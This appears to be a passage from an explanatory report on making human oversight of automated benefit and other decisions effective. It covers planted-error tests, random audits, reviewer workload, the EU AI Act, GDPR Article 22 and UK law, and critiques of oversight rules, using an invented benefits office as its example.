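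Suppose the office plants 20 wrong refusals in a day's queue and its reviewers catch 14. Their estimated detection rate is 14 / 20 = 70%, but because the test is so small, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from 48% to 85%. The reviewers might therefore catch anywhere from about 38 to 68 of the 80 real errors in the queue. A team that catches only half of all errors would still find 14 or more of the 20 planted ones about one time in 17.

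The interval narrows slowly as the office plants more errors. The table assumes that reviewers always catch 70% of them and spend 2.5 minutes on each.

| Planted | Caught | 95% confidence interval | Review time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 500 | 350 | 66% to 74% | 20 hours 50 minutes |

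After two weeks of 20 planted errors a day, the office would have a fairly useful estimate of the share of errors its reviewers catch. This would take about 3% of their time. The office should not judge individual reviewers on one day's results, which vary widely by chance. If each of the four reviewers gets five planted errors a day, someone who catches 70% on average will find all five about one day in six and two or fewer about one day in six.

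Planting more errors narrows the interval but doesn't help if they are easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems were more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

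Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted images. If they caught all 34 in every 100 that were unrealistic, they caught 54 of the other 66, or about 82%. The flaws alone would exaggerate detection by six percentage points at most. A larger difference could come from threats that nobody thought to plant, or from a smuggler who hides a weapon more carefully than the software does.

The same thing could happen in an office, because someone who invents a wrong refusal knows what is wrong with it and will probably leave a clue in the file, such as a payslip that contradicts the payroll record. The cleaner's file contains no such clue. Planting real errors found through appeals would be more realistic, although this would still leave out errors that nobody noticed. The office must also remove every planted claim before any letter goes out, or the test will itself cause wrongful refusals.

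### Sampling claims that nobody flagged

Planted errors measure how well reviewers handle the cases they see. To find errors that the rules never flag, the office has to properly check a random sample of unflagged claims.

For a claim like the cleaner's, that means phoning him or his employer. If each check takes 40 minutes, one reviewer can do nine a day, which would take up a quarter of the office's review time. In the example, one unflagged claim in 471 is wrong, so the office could expect to find about seven errors in a year of 3,285 checks. From seven errors, it could conclude only that the true rate was probably between one in 230 and one in 1,200.

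Supervisors can find more errors per check by sampling more heavily from groups where errors are more common. Suppose 15 of the day's 20 unflagged errors are among 500 unflagged refusals. If supervisors checked nine of those refusals a day, they would find about 99 errors in a year. The office would still need a smaller sample of approved claims, or it would never learn about people it had overpaid. To estimate the overall error rate, it would have to weight the two samples by the size of each group.

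Ninety-nine corrections are few compared with the thousands of unflagged errors in a year. The larger benefit is that finding one error can help the office find others. Once a reviewer discovers that the cleaner's employer has credited him with someone else's hours, the office can check everyone on that employer's payroll and write a rule to catch similar cases.

### A judgment before the software's answer

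A caseworker could also decide each claim from the documents before she sees the software's decision. She would then have her own opinion to compare with the software's, which should make automation bias less likely. The child welfare screeners described earlier are indirect evidence for this, because they had information of their own.

This method also lets the office measure how seeing the software's answer affects a caseworker's accuracy. Suppose that on 100 claims the software got wrong, a caseworker was right on 80 before she saw its answer and on 60 afterwards. Seeing the answer led her to make 20 fewer correct decisions on those claims. The office would have to weigh that loss against the claims on which the software corrected her.

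Judging every case independently takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with experience of marking students' work 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient, and one participant pointed out that you still had to read and assess everything. Participants could also see the AI's marks throughout, so they lost the main benefit of judging independently, and three groups said they had felt biased.

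Asking a second person to check each claim is another way to get an independent opinion. Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether two searchers reduce the problem of rare targets, and warn that employing them may be too expensive. If the office had to fit both readings into the same 24 hours, each reader would get 1.25 minutes per claim. Under the search formula, two independent readings of that length catch the same number of errors as one reading of 2.5 minutes. A second reader would therefore help only by knowing or noticing things that the first would have missed even with more time.

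Reviewers have so little time per claim that it is best to reserve independent judgment for a few cases. The random sample suits this, because reviewers have to investigate those claims from scratch anyway.

### Designing the reviewer's job

Faas and colleagues ran four workshops, two with computer scientists and two with psychologists, in which the 12 markers checked marks, discussed the task and then designed a better screen on paper. Participants felt frustrated, bored or useless when they re-marked everything, and some were unsure whether their job was to mark or to oversee. One participant who only looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail had a better experience than the others in the group.

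The four groups tried to design systems that would keep reviewers from going back to marking. Two left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. All four wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could start with the most important ones, such as those with borderline fails, very high or low marks, or marks the AI was least confident about. They also wanted information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and contact with other markers. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, which could show several reviewers that they were seeing the same mistake.

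Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of job design into 12 considerations. They ask designers to think about

- variety and meaning in the work
- understanding of the AI and of the overseer's role, and feedback on results
- freedom over when and how to check
- relationships with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI
- overload and conflicts between roles.

Some of these changes have conflicting effects. A caseworker who sees more of the people affected may find her work more meaningful but also feel overwhelmed by responsibility. A counter of unchecked claims gives her feedback but may lead her to go back to reading every claim. A friendly, human-like AI may make her job less lonely, but she may find it harder to challenge when it makes mistakes.

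The workshops did not measure whether any design helped people catch more errors. The participants were aged 20 to 32, did the task once and had no real students waiting for their marks. Removing the "accept" button suits a task in which nobody has to approve each answer, but not the porter's refusal, which cannot go out until someone approves it. Sorting by the AI's confidence would push its confident mistakes to the bottom of the list.

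A screen can't give caseworkers practice in planning or deciding, so their managers have to schedule it. Each of the four reviewers could spend half an hour a day deciding a few ordinary claims without the software, which would take about 8% of the team's time. The team could also meet once a month to review its overrides and the errors found in the random sample, and to propose changes to the flagging rules. These meetings would restore the link between learning and planning in Sheridan's scheme, as long as someone there has the authority to change the rules.

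### Shorter watches and rotation

Short breaks improved detection in the laboratory experiments described earlier, which gives some reason to shorten watches. Aich and colleagues suggest that employers can deal with fatigue more effectively through scheduling than by monitoring people's bodies. They also conclude that time at the screen, time of day, task demands and the passivity that automation brings combine to affect air traffic controllers' vigilance. A fixed limit on time at the screen is therefore bound to be crude, because it accounts for only one of these factors.

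Frequent handovers use more staff time. If the outgoing and incoming duty officers overlap for a five-minute briefing, a 30-minute watch uses 35 minutes of staff time, or 17% more. A two-hour watch uses about 4% more. Rushing the briefing saves time but leaves the new officer without situation awareness.

Rotating tasks would add little work for an office where caseworkers finish one claim before opening the next, because they need no briefing when they switch. A caseworker could alternate an hour of flagged claims with an hour of phone calls for the random sample. The office could compare two timetables by planting errors under both and measuring the share caught. It would need about 300 planted errors for each timetable to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%. At 20 planted errors a day in total, the comparison would take a month.

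### Fewer alerts for a busy supervisor

A system could vary how many alerts it sends a supervisor from hour to hour, instead of changing her timetable. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this for submarines in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. In their scenario, a technician who tracks nearby vessels and prepares weapons also watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand networked devices. The display lists signs of a break-in alongside notices about printer software. Some alerts never clear because of how the system was installed, so the technician learns to ignore the display.

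The proposed system would estimate how busy the control room is from data that the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to anyone. More than 15 vessels nearby, three manoeuvres within an hour or a torpedo in the water would each count as a high load. It would also estimate how exposed the submarine is to a cyberattack, mainly from whether its communications are active. The system would then choose what to do with each alert: handle and log it automatically, ask the technician to check the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or send it to experts on shore if the submarine can reach them.

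Minor alerts would have to meet a higher threshold when the load is high, and the threshold for escalation would drop when exposure is high. The hardest case is when both are high, as when a submarine is near the surface in a crowded passage with its communications on. Conklin and colleagues say the decision should then depend on the alert's importance and access to help on shore, but they don't give thresholds.

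Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system. They hypothesize that such data can predict when people review less well, and say a clear negative result would be worth publishing. They also warn that hiding alerts could teach the technician to approve the remaining ones without thinking. They therefore require a log of every alert the system handles alone, and regular reviews in which the technician must check some of those alerts.

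The warning is reasonable, but fewer alerts could also make people more attentive. In the benefits office example, cutting the queue from 575 flags to 200 would raise the share that are real errors from 14% to 30%, and people tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are common. But the cut would also remove some real errors from the queue, and in the earlier comparison reviewers caught about the same number with either queue.

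An office has a safer option than a submarine because most of its decisions can wait. It can hold the weaker flags, and the letters that go with them, until a quieter hour. This would not work in an office that is always busy, because the setting for busy periods would become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Single cases and totals

A supervisor can't detect some errors by reading single cases, however well she reads them. Suppose the software wrongly refuses five in every 1,000 applicants who have one job and 15 in every 1,000 who have several. A supervisor who reads ten random claims from each group every working day would see about one wrong refusal a month from the first group and three from the second. Even if she recognised them all, she would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

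Someone who compares totals for the two groups could find the problem. If the office thoroughly re-checked 1,000 random claims from each group, it would expect to find 15 wrong refusals among people with several jobs and five in the other group. If the software treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide only about 4% of the time. The office could then investigate the cause, and might find that the software mishandles late payroll records like the porter's.

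Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs. Those in the systemic layer review results over days or weeks, for example to check whether accuracy is declining or one group is faring worse, and can retrain or redesign the system. Those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The same person may work in more than one layer, and a caseworker who can't fix a problem herself should be able to pass it to someone who can.

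Totals can also hide errors. If an update makes the software wrongly refuse 50 more people a day and wrongly pay 50 others, the refusal rate will not change. Refusal rates may also differ between two districts without any error, if incomes differ. Comparing error rates requires the thorough re-checks described above. Comparing them between groups also requires records of who belongs to each group, which an office may have good reasons not to collect.

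It should also be clear who is responsible for each layer of oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. In the benefits office, a caseworker may assume that the manager would notice a pattern in the monthly figures, while the manager assumes that a caseworker would have reported it.

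## What the law requires of human oversight

European and British laws require human involvement in many automated decisions, but they go into much more detail about what supervisors must be able to do than about how much time supervisors need or how many errors they should catch. The laws may not settle who was responsible for a pattern of errors that a caseworker and a manager each left to the other.

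If the invented benefits office is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the decisions its software makes about people. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, may also apply.

### The AI Act

The strictest duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. The Act divides these duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it.

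The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the provider's duties on oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisors must be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
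- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

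The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

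Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that supervisors must catch. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) quotes a European Parliament draft that would have required deployers to give supervisors "the necessary resources" for effective supervision. The final text requires only "the necessary support". A lawyer for the porter could argue that support includes enough time to read his file, but the office could answer that it had supplied a training course, a manual and a help desk.

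Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and the Act places only a modest duty on providers. They must enable supervisors to remain aware of the bias, but a caseworker who is aware of it can still follow a wrong refusal. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers also does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, the provider does not decide how many flags each caseworker must clear, so its warnings can do little about a queue that leaves her 2.5 minutes per claim.

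### Later deadlines and older systems

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
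|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other existing system | Only after a significant change to its design |

Under the exemption in the last row, a private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet these duties. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a provider could keep selling an old design to new customers after the deadline.

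The *Digital Omnibus* also softened the general duty on training, from ensuring that staff who work with AI understand it well enough to taking measures to support that understanding. The stricter duty to assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people remains, but it applies from the later dates. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Writing before the postponement, they advised hospitals to start training staff without delay. That advice is still sensible, because radiologists need to know how their software fails, whatever the deadline.

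The benefits office may fall outside the Act. Under the Act's definition, quoted by Dennstädt and colleagues, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and the recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A program that compares a porter's wages with an income limit might not qualify as an AI system, and nor might one that averages wages over a quarter, as the software in Michigan did, even though such averaging can harm thousands of people.

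### Decisions by software alone

The GDPR does not have this gap, because it counts even simple arithmetic as automated processing. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law permits it and provides suitable safeguards.

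Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Laux gives the example of software that recommends which students to admit. If an employee makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply, even though the recommendation may have determined the outcome. Organisations could therefore avoid the rule by having someone approve every output without reading it. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this by issuing joint guidance that says oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

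In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such information. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Under the ruling, Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

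The cleaner's refusal is clearly a decision by software alone. The porter's is harder to classify because his caseworker can overturn it, but she may have followed the software because she had no time to do anything else. The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not directly settle how to treat a hurried reviewer inside the organisation that runs the software.

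Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

The British test mainly determines which safeguards people get. An organisation may let software alone make most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as health records. A British benefits office could therefore admit that a 2.5-minute review is not meaningful involvement, stop reviewing refusals before issuing them and offer a proper review to anyone who asks.

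This might be better for the porter if he asks, because the caseworker would have more time for him. It would be worse for people who never ask, like the many in Michigan and Australia who did not reply to their notices.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The word "meaningful" came into this debate partly from arguments about weapons. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a campaign group used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons, and United Nations talks took it up the next year. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition. One definition the paper cites requires people to be able to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes", which at least makes time part of the test.

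Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person needs to do that. The table applies these conditions to a caseworker with 2.5 minutes per claim.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | The porter's claim | The cleaner's claim |
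|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would avert the harm | She can award the money | She never receives the claim |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it | The payment dates are in the file, if she has time to compare them | The file contains the wrong hours, so she would have to phone someone |
| Self-control | The ability to choose that action, carry it out and stay attentive | About 143 other flags are waiting for her that day | The same queue leaves no time to look for unflagged claims |
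| Fitting intentions | The wish to avert the harm | She wants to be fair, but her manager counts closed cases | She has the same incentives |

The overseer's causal power must be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-options* for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody acts on the supervisor's objections. A caseworker's power to override decisions is also a pseudo-option if a manager routinely reverses the overrides.

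In this scheme, attention is part of self-control. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job is at fault, and telling the supervisor to concentrate will not fix it. Employers can also influence intentions to some extent. Faas and colleagues accept that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but they think satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

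According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Fitting intentions are necessary because a caseworker who sees the payroll mistake but upholds the refusal out of spite is fully responsible but does not reduce any risk.

The conditions help diagnose what is missing, but they do not set a threshold for adequate oversight. Sterz and colleagues say that a supervisor needs only enough knowledge to achieve her objectives. In the benefits office example, hurried reviewers were assumed to catch 56 of the 80 errors in the queue. That may be enough if the objective is to prevent most wrong refusals, but not if the office tells every applicant that someone has properly checked the decision.

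### Who is overseeing what

Gaube and colleagues developed a broader framework after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a caseworker who stops some wrong refusals is partly effective even if they lack one of the four conditions, but meeting all four is not enough if the caseworker prevents no harm.

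The framework separates the *task layer*, where people and software do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene. In the framework's hospital example, the radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is part of the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy belong to the oversight layer.

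The caseworker who approves refusals is more like the radiologist with the AI tool than like the auditor. If that comparison holds, the office has people who help make decisions but may have nobody who oversees how those people and the software work together. The boundary between helping and overseeing isn't sharp, though, because Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as real-time oversight, the layer that deals with single outputs. An office could avoid the ambiguity by writing down which errors each person is supposed to catch.

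Article 26's duty to monitor the system fits the systemic layer described earlier. People in the compliance layer would check whether caseworkers have the training and authority that the article requires. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight more narrowly, so that monitoring a system's performance does not count as oversight by itself. Under their definition, an office could have excellent caseworkers but no one responsible for noticing that refusals had doubled in one district.

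### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and published his criticism of them in 2022. His argument, as Sterz and colleagues and Laux report it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight rules rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly cannot do this. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and judge badly how accurate a prediction is.
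3. The rules therefore give little protection, but they make flawed systems look acceptable because a person appears to be in charge.
4. So before an agency relies on human oversight, it should have to show that people can oversee that particular system, and institutions should review whether to use the system at all.

The second premise is probably too strong as a general claim. The people who checked a web agent's work caught about half its errors, and call screeners in Allegheny County were more likely to reject wrong risk scores than correct ones. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators found a system's mistakes, and Laux notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on bias. But Green's conclusion needs only the weaker claim that nobody can assume people will succeed, and the experiments support that claim well.

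Some of the failures may be avoidable. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains one answer, the software decides alone, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. The method could help a doctor whose software narrows 20 possible diagnoses to three, but it would not help a caseworker who can only award or refuse, because a set with both outcomes rules out neither.

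The third premise is about how institutions and the public react. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If that human catches little, people will trust the system more than they should. But Michigan and Australia adopted systems that made findings or raised debts with no person reviewing many of the cases. Agencies evidently don't always need a human reviewer to justify using an automated system. Dropping oversight rules without replacing them would not have stopped either scheme.

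Green does want something in their place, and the fourth premise is the most persuasive part of his argument. Under it, Michigan would have had to test its averaging rule and its investigators before accusing anyone. But the best evidence about supervisors comes from their ordinary work, which can't begin until the agency has the evidence. An agency could avoid this problem by running the software alongside its existing process for a few months, without letting it decide anything, and comparing three error rates: staff working as before, the software alone, and the software with reviewers under realistic time limits. If existing staff wrongly refuse 3% of applicants and the software with hurried reviewers wrongly refuses 1%, requiring perfect oversight before the switch would also harm people.

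### Distrust as a design principle

Laux accepts that supervisors may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes building institutions that allow for this. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, which holds that citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections, courts and limited powers are designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Similarly, people could have good reason to trust an AI system if its supervisors were themselves subject to checks.

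He lists six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In the benefits office, periodical mandates might mean that the person who audits refusals holds the job for two years and then hands it to someone with no stake in defending earlier audits. Collective decisions might mean that a caseworker, a lawyer and an engineer must agree before a flagging rule is changed. Justiciability would mean that the porter could challenge his refusal in a court or tribunal.

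Laux also distinguishes supervisors who shape a decision before the system produces its result from those who correct it afterwards. The caseworker and the auditor need different safeguards, because the caseworker may defer to the software when she has no time, and the auditor may review refusals too leniently because he depends on the office for his next contract.

This answers Green better than telling caseworkers to be more careful, because it does not depend on any one person noticing an error. But it is a set of principles, not a tested design. Every extra check costs money, and people who know that someone else will check a case may look less carefully themselves. In Robodebt, tribunals set debts aside, as a system built on distrust would intend, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Outside review protected the scheme's other targets only when someone could force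 the department to apply a ruling to all of them.

### Dignity and the right to be heard

Some people defend human review on grounds other than accuracy. Laux lists dignity, legitimacy, accountability and human autonomy among the reasons people give for it. On this view, a state that takes away someone's rent money owes him a person who will listen to his explanation and answer for the decision, even if the software would have been right just as often.

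The argument is strong. The porter may know facts that no database contains, and even if they do not change the decision, being refused by someone who has heard them is different from having nobody to tell. Green's evidence about missed errors does not weaken this argument, because a person can listen properly and still make mistakes.

But the argument doesn't support what the caseworker does. She reads the porter's file for 2.5 minutes and never speaks to him, so he has not been heard. A conversation alone would not be enough either. The bankers talked to their customers, but they could only apologise for the software's refusals, not change them. To respect the porter's right to be heard, the office would have to let him speak to someone who can award the money.

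The office could not offer a conversation to everyone it refuses. If it refuses 600 people a day and each conversation takes 40 minutes, it would need 400 hours a day. If 5% of those people asked for one, it would need 20 hours a day, which is most of its reviewers' time. A right to a hearing on request is therefore workable only if few people use it or the office hires more staff. An office that justifies human review as a matter of dignity should not also count that review as proof that its error rate is low.

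### Taking the blame without the control

Weak oversight can also harm the supervisor. Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose the porter loses his flat and a newspaper asks why. The record shows that a trained caseworker confirmed the refusal at 9:42, but not that she had 143 other flags to clear or that her manager had chosen the number of reviewers. The office can truthfully say that she had the authority to overturn the decision, and it can discipline her for a mistake that its staffing made likely.

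Blaming the caseworker would be partly or wholly wrong on Sterz and colleagues' account, because they hold that responsibility requires knowledge and self-control as well as the power to act. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". But not every supervisor who misses an error is in a moral crumple zone. If the caseworker had ten minutes, opened the payslips and ignored them, she should bear some of the blame.

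*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This suggests that people notice when they have no real control. The finding covers how participants felt, not how others would have judged them. If it holds at work, a second problem is that a caseworker who feels her decisions change nothing may stop trying to get them right, while her employer still holds her responsible for them.

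The AI Act offers some protection here because it requires the deployer to provide competent and supported supervisors. Dennstädt and colleagues give the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, an employer that is fined can still blame its staff. Member states also decide how far to fine public authorities, so a benefits office may face less pressure than a bank.

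### What a regulator could ask for

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked about human oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart identifies who is responsible for oversight, but it is not evidence that they can do the job. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it remains hard for regulators to define when oversight is effective or when a supervisor understands a system well enough, and the tests will be complex.

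A regulator could start with four kinds of evidence, each of which an office could satisfy while still missing errors.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How an office could do well and still miss errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether supervisors could have read the file | It leaves files open on the screen, or flags fewer claims |
| Override rate | Whether supervisors ever disagree with the software | They overturn the wrong decisions |
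| Share of planted errors caught | Whether supervisors detect known kinds of error | It plants errors that are easier to find than real ones |
| A timed shutdown drill | Whether someone can stop the system | Nobody notices when a real shutdown is necessary |

If the regulator required ten minutes per case, the office could comply by narrowing its rules to flag only 144 claims a day. Every review would then meet the standard, but many of the wrong refusals that caseworkers used to see would go out unreviewed. Any minimum review time should therefore come with a check on the claims that the rules no longer flag.

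Override rates are even easier to misread. Of the office's 575 daily flags, 80 are real errors. A perfect team would overturn those 80, or 13.9% of the queue. A team that overturned 80 claims at random would have the same override rate but would correct only about 11 errors and reverse about 69 correct decisions. A rate near zero is more informative, but only if the regulator knows that the queue contains many real errors.

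A shutdown drill should include getting permission as well as pressing the button. The office settles about 417 claims an hour, so a four-hour wait for a director's approval lets nearly 1,700 more decisions through. The drill should also test what happens to people waiting for money while the software is off, because a duty officer who expects chaos may hesitate to shut it down.

The regulator would need to collect the evidence before deployers delete it. The AI Act lets them delete most logs after six months if that suits the system's purpose, but harm can be discovered much later. Some Robodebt notices, for example, concerned earnings from five years before. An inspector who arrives a year after the porter's refusal may find the decision and the caseworker's name, but no record of how long she had the file open or how many flags she cleared that morning.

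An office could do well on all four measures and still refuse the cleaner every month, because none of the measures covers claims that no caseworker opens. To find cases like his, the regulator would also have to ask for the results of random checks on unflagged refusals.
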